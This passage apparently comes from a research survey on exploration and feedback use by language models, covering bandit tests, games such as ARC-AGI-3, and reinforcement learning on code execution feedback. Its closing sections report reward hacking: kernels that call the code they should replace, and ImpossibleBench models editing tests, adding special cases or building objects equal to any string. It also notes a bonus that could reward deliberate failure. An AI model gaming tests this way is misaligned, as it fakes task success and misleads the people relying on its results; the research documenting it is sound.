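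The table shows results over 500 rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The figures for the standard algorithms come from 1,000 runs each, and the figures for the model come from 20 runs.

| Player | Runs with a suffix failure | Rounds on the best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| Greedy policy | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
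| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 0% | 70% | 37.2 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |

At temperature 0, Llama did much worse than the greedy policy, which samples every arm once before it commits to one. The exact figures fit what would happen if Llama chose one arm at the start of each run, never tried another, and happened to pick the best arm in two of the 20 runs.

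In Gurjar and colleagues' experiment, setting the temperature to 1.5 eliminated suffix failures and reduced regret from 90.0 to 34.6, which is most of the improvement that DORA achieved. These results are more favorable to temperature than the paper's conclusion that it cannot produce reliable exploration. The paper also describes a falling temperature as better than every fixed one, but its table shows slightly more regret for the falling temperature than for a fixed 1.5. DORA had the lowest regret of the model's set-ups, but its lead over a high fixed temperature is uncertain because each set-up had only 20 runs.

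DORA's success here also doesn't count as in-context exploration as defined in the first section, because the schedule determined when to explore and when to stop. Setting the schedule also required knowing the length of the game in advance. In DORA's main tests, on text-based games, the model itself set λ at each step, and DORA raised the score of Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, from 31.4% to 45.5% on a set of cooking tasks.

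Psychologists distinguish random exploration from directed exploration, which favours options the player knows little about. Nie and colleagues cite studies in which people mixed the two. UCB's bonus is a form of directed exploration, while temperature adds only random exploration. The successful GPT-4 prompt ran at temperature 0, so its exploration could not have come from random sampling.

None of these studies had a 2025 or 2026 reasoning model play a complete bandit game. Harris and Slivkins tested such models only on single decisions, and Gurjar and colleagues used small models that do not reason at length. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which showed suffix failures, are older or smaller models, so it remains open how often current frontier models would fail in the same way.

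### From bandits to code

None of the experiments compares how well a model plays bandits with how well it codes. Whether the results apply to coding depends on how closely a coding task resembles a bandit, and several features that make bandits hard are weaker or absent in coding tasks.

The most obvious difference between bandits and programming is noise. The greedy policy gets stuck in a bandit because a good arm can return a reward of 0 by chance. A program run twice on the same input usually gives the same result, so if each program counts as an arm, one run reveals what it does on that test. Banihashem and colleagues give an example of two arms with fixed but unknown rewards. A player who makes two choices and keeps the better result tries both arms, and afterwards everyone knows which is better.

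But rewards are noisy again if each arm is an approach to the problem and each program is a single attempt at implementing it. Suppose a task needs a particular algorithm. The agent's first program using it has an indexing error and fails every test, while a program based on a simple rule of thumb passes 60% of them. An agent that always continues with the best-scoring approach will keep patching the rule of thumb and never return to the right algorithm. This is the same trap as in the five-armed bandit, and rerunning the tests will not reveal it, because the bad luck occurred when the model wrote the program.

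Bandit tests also differ from coding tasks in their aim. A bandit player's regret grows with every poor choice, but a coding agent needs only one correct program, and a failed attempt usually wastes only time and tokens. Best-arm identification is a closer match to coding. The player either has a fixed number of trials before naming the best arm, or stops when the chance of error is low enough. Because only the final answer counts, the player should explore more than one trying to limit regret would. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) studies both versions. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, performed comparably to specialised algorithms when trained specifically for such problems. The paper did not test general-purpose language models.

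Scoring only the best attempt does not prevent the trap, however. Banihashem and colleagues analyse a series of players who each make a few choices, knowing all earlier results, and explore only as much as benefits themselves. Even if only the best result of each player's turn counts, there is always some chance that the series will abandon the better arm for good. The proof assumes noisy rewards and idealised players, so it applies to coding only by analogy, for example to a sequence of agent sessions that share notes. Each session has little reason to retest an approach recorded as a failure.

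Bandits with meaningless arms do not test how prior knowledge affects a coding agent. A model that recognises a standard problem can often choose a workable approach before running anything, just as GPT-4o could suggest a good title from an abstract. The same knowledge may also narrow the search if every attempt starts from the same familiar idea.

Feedback on code also carries much more information than the reward in a simple bandit, which is a 0 or a 1 and gives information about only one arm. When the agent in the InterCode example listed a table's columns, that single command corrected its beliefs about the database and ruled out many faulty queries. Exploration in code therefore depends heavily on choosing an informative command and interpreting the result, skills that none of the bandit tests in this section measure. A model could play bandits well and still debug badly because it misdiagnoses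 errors.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to identify exploration from single decisions by giving GPT-3.5 and the standard algorithms the same 30-round histories. Even UCB was hard to recognise this way. It picked the least-chosen arm 46% of the time after random histories but only 9% of the time after histories that UCB itself had produced. Whether a choice is too cautious or too adventurous depends on what came before it. This also applies to the logs of coding agents, such as when an agent reruns a test or returns to an old idea.

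Performance tuning is the closest parallel to bandits because its feedback is noisy. An optimisation that looks slower in one timing run may be faster on average, so the agent has to decide whether to measure it again or move on. In the *FrontierRefactor* experiment, timing feedback that allowed for noise did not help GPT-6 Astra, but the experiment was too small to show whether the agent had trouble weighing uncertain measurements or had no better optimisation to try.

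## Exploration in games and unfamiliar environments

In a bandit task, the player knows the rules, and pulling one arm doesn't change the rewards from the others. In a game, an action can open or close later options, so a player may need several moves to reach what it wants to learn about. If nobody has explained the rules, it must also guess what each action does and find a way to test the guess. But most of the games below involve no chance once play begins, so a single trial can answer a question that would take many pulls of a noisy arm.

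### Combining elements

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) used the video game Little Alchemy 2 in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time. If a pair works, the player can use the result in later combinations. All ten pairs of the starting elements work, but across the whole game only 3,452 of 259,560 pairs do, or about one in 75. Trying untested pairs at random therefore works often at first but rarely later.

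Each model had 500 trials and saw the rules, its inventory and a record of its earlier attempts.

| Player | Elements discovered, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Human players | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The exception was o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The human figure comes from 29,493 people, who played only about 159 trials each on average, and 90% stopped before 500. The table therefore understates how far the weaker models were behind people and overstates o1's lead. Players have also published the game's recipes online, so o1 may have memorized some of them.

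To find out how the players chose, Pan and colleagues gave every element two scores. The first, uncertainty, is high for elements the player has rarely used:

uncertainty = √(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of trials so far and t is the number of times the player has chosen that element. After 100 trials, an element the player has never used scores 2.15, and one it has used 20 times scores 0.47. This is much like the bonus that UCB gives to arms it has seldom pulled.

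The second score, empowerment, measures how many further discoveries an element is likely to lead to. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The empowerment of combining A and B is

P(A and B combine) × Σ P(the result is i) × E(i),

where the sum runs over all elements i and E(i) is the empowerment of i. If one uses the counts above as values, a one-in-ten chance of making "human" is worth 8.3, far more than a certain "alien". A neural network from an earlier study of human players supplied the estimates, and Pan and colleagues adjusted them after each success or failure.

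They then tested how well the two scores predicted each player's choices. People used both uncertainty and empowerment. GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mainly on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. As in the bandit tests, randomness added variety but did not make the choices better informed. Raising the temperature made the weaker models repeat fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried also failed.

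GPT-4o reached 43 elements when prompted to reason step by step, check past attempts and think about future possibilities, which was not a statistically significant improvement. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, came close to the human level. In trial 200, it searched its past attempts, found that it had never combined "city" with "water", and suggested that the result might be a port. The combination failed, as had earlier attempts to combine water with "village" and "park". R1 avoided repeating combinations, but more of its new ones failed than o1's or people's did.

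Pan and colleagues base their claim that models "think too fast" on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through 80 layers in sequence. The feature that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1 and the one that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2, but the one that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72. They infer that the model settles on a choice before it has worked out which elements can be used to make more elements.

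I find this only partly convincing. A feature in layer 1 can predict the choice even if the model makes it elsewhere, for instance by reflecting how often an element appears in the prompt. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so that feature evidently did more than guide exploration. The account fits the success of reasoning models, which can write down what they work out about one candidate and use it when they consider the next. But Pan and colleagues could not examine o1's internal activity, and they say the underlying cause remains unclear.

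### Searching a grid

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) shows a different weakness in a much simpler task. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models on a five-by-five grid. In one version, the agent could see its own coordinates and the reward's. In the other, the reward was in a random cell and the agent saw only its own position.

The models did well when they could see the reward and much worse when they had to search for it. Each visit to a cell shows whether the reward is there, so the search requires no statistics or knowledge of the world, and going up and down the rows finds the reward within 24 moves. But the models kept returning to cells they had already visited. Prompting them to use their record of visited cells to pick an unexplored one helped, but did not fix the problem. A conventional reinforcement learning agent eventually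 solved the task, though it had many rounds of training, which the language models did not.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the reward an agent never finds from the reward it finds but fails to collect. Most of the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, explored no better than an agent that moved at random. The exceptions were Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even for Mistral Large, about three-quarters of the lost reward in one setting was reward it had found but failed to collect.

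Some games also test skills that have little to do with exploration. When Sasso and colleagues had GPT-4o play Atari games from screenshots, it correctly identified that it had to fetch a key in Montezuma's Revenge, but it couldn't time its jumps and scored no points. Turn-based games avoid this problem because they don't require precise timing.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games, which it calls environments, built to test exploration. At each turn the agent receives one or more pictures, each a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. It then presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or selects a cell, depending on the game. It gets no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the agent has to learn the rules by acting and watching what changes.

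Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules the agent has discovered so far. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the level's score is

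min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% of the credit. Each level is weighted by its number, and an agent can't score more on a game than the weighted share of levels it completed. The overall score is the average across games. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, so an agent does best to think as long as it needs to and make only moves that give it information or bring it closer to winning.

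About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, with ten people trying each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public games' logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

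When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the model scored 0.25% under the original rules, which compared agents with the second-best of the ten testers.

Scores this low come mainly from unfinished levels, not from the squared penalty. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so an agent that finished every level just before the cutoff would still score 4%. In a game with six levels, finishing only the first is worth at most 1/21, or 4.8%. An average of 0.50% is equivalent to earning that maximum in about one game in ten and scoring zero in the rest.

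Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the latest results, published on December 4, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first at 81.2%, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. All these figures come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, or scaffold.

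A low score does not show which skill was missing, because an agent that misreads the grid may explore as badly as one that chooses poor experiments. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the results depend on perception, not planning. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, pointing to a game in which Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness developed at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. But the foundation says the Duke harness is similar to a later competition entry in which a model examines the game by running Python. If the Duke harness also let the model use code to read the grid, the 97.1% score does not rule out a problem with perception.

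### The same model with a better memory

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differ in what the model retains from earlier moves.

The Standard harness passes on the notes the model writes in its visible replies. According to OpenAI's description in July, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model could see its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and condenses old material instead of deleting it. The table compares the scores, in per cent. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's own version of such a harness, run on the easier public games.

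| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no private reasoning | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. The gap is smallest at maximum effort, where it is still 35.9 points. The press also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

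Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the other. This makes sense if the model had to work out the game again every turn when it lost its earlier reasoning, but only once when it kept that reasoning. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

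These results suggest that much of the agents' apparent inability to learn from experience came from losing the record of what they had learned. The bandit experiments hinted at this, since a summary of past rewards improved some models' play. It also explains why history helps here but hurt the small models that Verma and İşcan studied. When those models resampled, the prompt still contained the whole task, so they lost little by forgetting a bad program. In ARC-AGI-3, the prompt doesn't contain the rules, so an agent that forgets what it discovered has to discover it again.

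With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Every exploratory move counts as an action, so it can't have won by trying everything. ARC Prize now finds that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even in games they could solve.

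In a separate test where Astra could run code, it built a small model of each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so Astra's results in that test are not comparable with theirs.

The Provider Adapter changes two things at once, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports how much each contributes to the gap between the harnesses. ARC Prize can't read the model's private reasoning, so it doesn't know whether the useful part was the rules, the plans or a list of ideas the model had ruled out. Better memory could raise the score by helping the model choose better experiments, or just by keeping it from repeating experiments and losing track of its plan. The score counts all actions together, so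 it doesn't separate these effects.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness measures the model's ability. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with their past reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Provider Adapter is the closer match for coding agents, at least where the scaffold keeps the model's reasoning, as Codex does.

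Neither harness shows how much a model discovered during play and how much it knew beforehand. Newer models appeared after the benchmark's format became public, and their developers may have trained them on similar games. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

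ARC-AGI-3 games are also deterministic and have a fixed goal, so a model can score 100% on them without having to judge whether a good idea failed only through bad luck. In a bandit problem, a greedy player can get stuck on a worse option because it abandons the best one after a few unlucky results.

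## Reinforcement learning on execution feedback

The repair experiments described so far mostly tested models as released. In 2024, Gehring and colleagues instead used multi-turn reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whole sequences of attempts and test results. Before training, three attempts with feedback solved about as many competition problems as three independent attempts. After training, the larger of their two models solved nearly ten percentage points more with feedback.

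### How RLEF trains a model

In reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF), the model reads a programming problem and writes a program, and the scaffold runs it on the public tests. If any test fails, the scaffold adds a message to the conversation and prompts the model to try again. The message gives each failed input with the expected and observed output, or reports that the program crashed, took too long or ran out of memory. The conversation ends when a program passes every public test, or after three attempts. The scaffold runs the private tests only after the conversation ends, and only on the last program.

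The reward is 1 if that program passes all the tests, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. Each response without valid code reduces the reward by 0.2, and a further penalty increases as the model's answers diverge from the original model's.

An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses these rewards to update the model's weights in small steps. It makes a response more likely if the run ended better than expected, and less likely if it ended worse. Before each response, a second network predicts the remaining reward from the conversation so far. If it predicts −0.4 before the second attempt and that attempt passes every test, the response has an advantage of 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4, ignoring the drift penalty, and PPO makes every token in it more likely. The failed first attempt also gets credit, because the run ended in success.

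The network makes one prediction per turn. After training with one prediction per token instead, the smaller model scored 13.7% on the test problems, compared with 16.0% when the network made one per turn.

The training problems came from CodeContests, the set of competition problems that Zheng and colleagues also used. In one example, the trained model with 70 billion parameters solved a problem on its third attempt, after feedback on the first two. The task was to find the largest remainder when a is divided by b, for whole numbers with l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r, where l and r are given. The first program printed half of r, and the feedback showed that for l = 8 and r = 26 it printed 13 instead of 12. The second program tried every divisor from l to r. This gives correct answers but would take about two minutes when r is close to a billion, and the feedback reported that the program took too long.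 The third program tried only the first whole number above half of r (or l, if that is larger) as the divisor, and passed all the tests.

As with Self-Debugging, the prompt already contained the public tests and their answers.

### Three turns against three independent answers

The table gives the percentage of the 165 CodeContests test problems that each model solved when it could write three programs and submit one.

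| Model | Three independent answers | Up to three turns with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 | +9.8 |
| GPT-4o, without RLEF | 25.3 | 24.3 | −1.0 |

The untrained models gained little or nothing from feedback at an equal budget, as in most of the earlier comparisons. RLEF raised the 70B model's score over three turns by 12.7 points, but it also raised the model's score on independent answers by 4.1 points, so part of the improvement came from writing better programs in general. The 8B model got slightly worse at independent answers, so its improvement over three turns must come from its later attempts.

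These runs used a temperature of 0.2, which can favour repair. Gehring and colleagues also compared different turn limits at a temperature of 1.0. Before training, the 8B model mostly did best with independent answers. After training, with the total number of programs held equal, runs of three, five or ten turns consistently beat independent answers for both models, and five turns worked best.

The benefit of training carried over only partly to easier problems. After training, feedback raised the 8B model's score on MBPP+ by 6.1 points, up from 2.2, and the 70B model's by 4.6, up from 3.3. On HumanEval+, feedback lowered the 8B model's score by 1.4 points before training and raised it by 2.0 afterward, but it raised the 70B model's score by 1.8 points both before and after.

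Other kinds of training worked less well. Fine-tuning the 70B model to imitate the final programs from over 313,000 successful multi-turn runs left its test score almost unchanged at 27.2%. Reinforcement learning on single answers did better. Although the 70B model received no feedback during that training, it then solved 32.9% of the test problems over three turns, compared with 27.3% with independent answers. Some of its ability to use feedback therefore emerged without practice. The effect was much smaller in the 8B model, which scored 10.9% over three turns and 9.9% with independent answers.

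### Feedback from the wrong problem

Before training, the Llama models made only small edits between attempts and often resubmitted the same program, even though the feedback showed its errors. After training, they changed their programs much more. The gain may have come from learning to correct the faults that the tests exposed, or simply from no longer repeating the same program, in which case three turns would work like three varied samples.

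To distinguish between these, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models the false feedback mentioned in the first section, the test output of a wrong solution to another problem. The conversation still ended as soon as the model's program passed the true public tests, so a request for another attempt still meant that the last program had failed, but the test output given with it was irrelevant.

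With false feedback, both models repaired far fewer of their failed programs. Their pass@1 (here, the chance that a single run ends in a correct program) also fell, and the gap between true and false feedback widened as the turn limit rose. With true feedback, pass@1 kept rising with more turns. If the models had only been producing varied attempts, irrelevant feedback would not have hurt them unless it misled them. The trained models therefore responded to the feedback's content, and at least part of their gain probably came from targeted correction. Verma's placebo experiments on small untrained models found no such clear effect.

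By contrast, pass@10, counted over ten runs, fell only slightly. The paper concludes that models given false feedback resort to producing a series of varied programs, one of which may be right.

The drop in pass@10 is small partly because repeated runs can mask the effect of feedback on each run. Suppose a run succeeds on some problem with probability 0.4 given true feedback and 0.3 given false feedback. Over ten runs, the chances of at least one success are 1 − 0.6¹⁰ and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 99% and 97%, so a gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to about 2. On a harder problem, where the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.03, the chances over ten runs are 34% and 26%, and the gap is easy to see. The small drop therefore suggests that few problems became solvable only because of the feedback, and that it mostly let the models find in one run a solution they could otherwise have found in several.

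The gains from training also shrank as the number of attempts grew. With three programs and one submission, RLEF raised the 70B model's test score from 27.5% to 40.1%. With 100 programs and ten submissions, it raised the score from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a loss of diversity under reinforcement learning, discussed in the next section. Another likely reason is that, with 100 programs, the model without RLEF already solves many of the problems that training makes easier.

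The researchers also trained the 8B model without test results. It had to write three programs every time, and only the last one counted. It scored 10.9% on the test problems, compared with 16.0% for normal RLEF. This gap is harder to interpret than the one from false feedback, because the model lost the stopping rule as well as the details of the test results. If its first program was correct, it had to recognise this and repeat the program twice.

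More tests did not help much. When the scaffold used up to 20 tests per problem, including private ones, the 8B model's score rose by 0.9 points on the validation problems but fell by 1.6 on the test problems. The 70B model reached 41.2% on the test problems, a gain of either 1.1 or 3.2 points, because the paper gives its usual score as 40.1% in the tables and 38.0% in parts of the text. This gain may come partly from better decisions about when to stop, since extra tests catch more wrong programs.

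### Why training can teach a model not to revise

In RLEF, the model gets another attempt only after a known failure, so repeating the same program never earns a reward. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where repeating an answer can earn one. The model answers a problem and is then asked to correct any error and answer again, without test results or any hint about whether its first answer was right. Huang and colleagues had found this kind of self-correction, called intrinsic self-correction, to be ineffective.

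Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems by rewarding its second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to leave its first answer unchanged most of the time.

They attribute this collapse to two strategies that earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can learn to improve a weak first answer, or it can learn to write its best answer at once and then repeat it. Only the first strategy would help the model correct its errors on new problems, but the reward does not favour it.

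Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages. First, it rewards the second answer while holding the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can then raise its reward only by revising. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus,

α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is positive when the model fixes a wrong answer, negative when it spoils a right one, and zero otherwise.

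In principle, this could teach a model to fail on purpose. With α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α in total, more than the 2 for two right answers. There is no sign of this on the maths problems, where first-answer accuracy was the same with and without the bonus:

| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
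| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

The paper's headline figure is the improvement in the last column, from −11.2 to +4.4, or 15.6 points. Most of this came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which it did on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The gain in fixing wrong answers was larger on code. After training on MBPP, Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 15.2% of HumanEval problems on the second attempt, up from 7.9%, and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

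SCoRe was compared with resampling only on maths. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the budget to correct the other half raised it by 10.5 points. The second prompt said only that there might be an error, so there was no feedback to falsify, and the results show only the value of revisiting the old answer. In Verma and İşcan's experiments, showing small untrained models their old program usually did harm, but SCoRe shows that training can make an old attempt useful even without test results.

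### Rewarding each program separately

RLEF gives its main reward only at the end of a run. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that waiting is unnecessary for code, because whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, not on earlier attempts. A model can in principle write a correct program on the next turn, however bad the previous one was.

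Their method, μCode, therefore treats the task as imitation. In each round of training, the model attempts each problem over several turns with feedback, and a second network, the verifier, learns to score programs by how likely they are to be correct. For each problem, the system then picks the highest-scoring program the model has written and trains the model to produce it from every point in every conversation about that problem.

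The premise is true of an ideal programmer, who would solve the problem on the first attempt and never need feedback, but a real model needs feedback because it can't reliably do this. μCode trains the model on the same target program whatever the tests reported, so training does not specifically reward fixing the fault they exposed. The model can still learn to use the feedback if this helps it predict the target.

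In the evaluation, the model wrote five programs on each of three turns, and the public tests and the verifier selected the best one each time. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model solved 48.5% of MBPP problems before training, 47.9% after training on its own successful runs, and 50.7% after μCode training. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 34.3%, 39.6% and 41.7%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the three versions scored within about two percentage points of each other on both benchmarks.

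Jain and colleagues also found that the small model's accuracy rose more from turn to turn when it was trained with μCode than in the other versions. They attribute this to better use of the feedback. All the versions had the same number of extra attempts, so that number cannot explain the difference. But the difference could come from more varied programs, as the gains from RLEF might have. The main experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they include neither false feedback nor a comparison with 15 independent programs.

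### When the feedback is a measurement

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write GPU kernels that replace standard operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. GPU kernels are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Speed is part of the goal, so running the code gives information that is hard to get from reading it.

An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. For example, a correct kernel that runs at half PyTorch's speed scores 0.8. After each turn, the model receives its earlier kernels, the results of running them, and summaries of its reasoning.

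The reward for a turn is its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. The next turn's score is multiplied by 0.4, the one after by 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. If the first kernel is wrong, the second runs at half of PyTorch's speed and the third runs at 1.2 times its speed, the scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.5, and the rewards are 0.56, 1.4 and 1.5. The first kernel gets some reward because it led to better ones, but less than the 1.5 it would get if every kernel received the best score.

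Baronio and colleagues compared repair with resampling by having each model generate 128 kernels per task and varying how many were repairs and how many were new samples. The table gives the speed of the fastest correct kernel relative to PyTorch, averaged over 100 new tasks. A task with no correct kernel counts as zero.

| Model | 128 independent kernels | 32 runs of 4 turns | 16 runs of 8 turns |
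|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Trained on single kernels | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Kevin, trained over several turns | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Repair beat resampling for all three models, including the untrained one, though the budget was measured in kernels, which leaves out the longer prompts that repair needs. Kevin gained far more from repair than the other two, but was slightly worse than the model trained on single kernels when neither could revise. Training over several turns therefore improved Kevin's revisions but not its first attempts.

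That improvement was more in speed than in correctness. With eight turns, both trained models produced a correct kernel for 82% of tasks, and both beat PyTorch on 43%. Kevin's kernels were at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on 20% of tasks, compared with 16% for the other model. Kevin's higher average may therefore come from large speedups on a few tasks.

The comparison does not show how much the timings contributed. A model given a working kernel can try further changes to it, and the evaluation keeps the fastest result whether or not the model had information about which changes helped. Measuring the timings' contribution would require a condition that provides the old kernels with missing or false timings. The *FrontierRefactor* experiment included blind retries, which accounted for most of the gain.

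### Training agents on whole repositories

In all of these training experiments, the system decided which tests to run. A repository agent makes that choice itself, so training could improve both which feedback it seeks and how it responds. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) applied multi-turn reinforcement learning to such an agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They describe single-answer training as a degenerate case of interaction in which the environment returns no feedback.

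Golubev and colleagues' agent had a pass@1 of 35% on May tasks and 31% on June tasks from SWE-rebench, the benchmark of recent issues that Badertdinov and Golubev used for their log analysis. They report that this is competitive with larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3-0324. The training can therefore produce a capable repository agent, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether the agent makes better use of its test results or just writes better first patches.

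### Passing the tests without correcting the error

Reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task. In early experiments with smaller models, Baronio and colleagues often found that the generated kernel just called the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. Even the larger model sometimes rewrote a trivial step and left the computationally demanding one in PyTorch.

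The training algorithm reinforces such a trick especially strongly when the trick is rare and honest attempts fail. It calculates each kernel's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the kernel's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If one kernel in a group of 16 scores and the rest get 0, that kernel's advantage is about 3.9. If eight kernels had scored equally, each would have an advantage of 1. Baronio and colleagues responded by starting with a stronger model and adding rules that gave detected cheats a score of 0.

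Models also cheat after training is finished. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. Some versions change one expected output, and others add a test that conflicts with an existing one. The prompt told models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

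In the first section's example, such a test might require `second_largest` to return 4 for `[5, 5, 3]`. An agent could add a line that returns 4 for exactly this list. It would have used the feedback from the failed test to pass it, but the program would now be wrong.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests and 76% of those with one changed output. On competition problems with one changed output, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that got around them. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function would return a different result the second time a test called it.

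The models could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more likely to try cheating after honest attempts fail. Extra submissions also give a model more chances to cheat successfully, so the feedback may not explain all of the increase.

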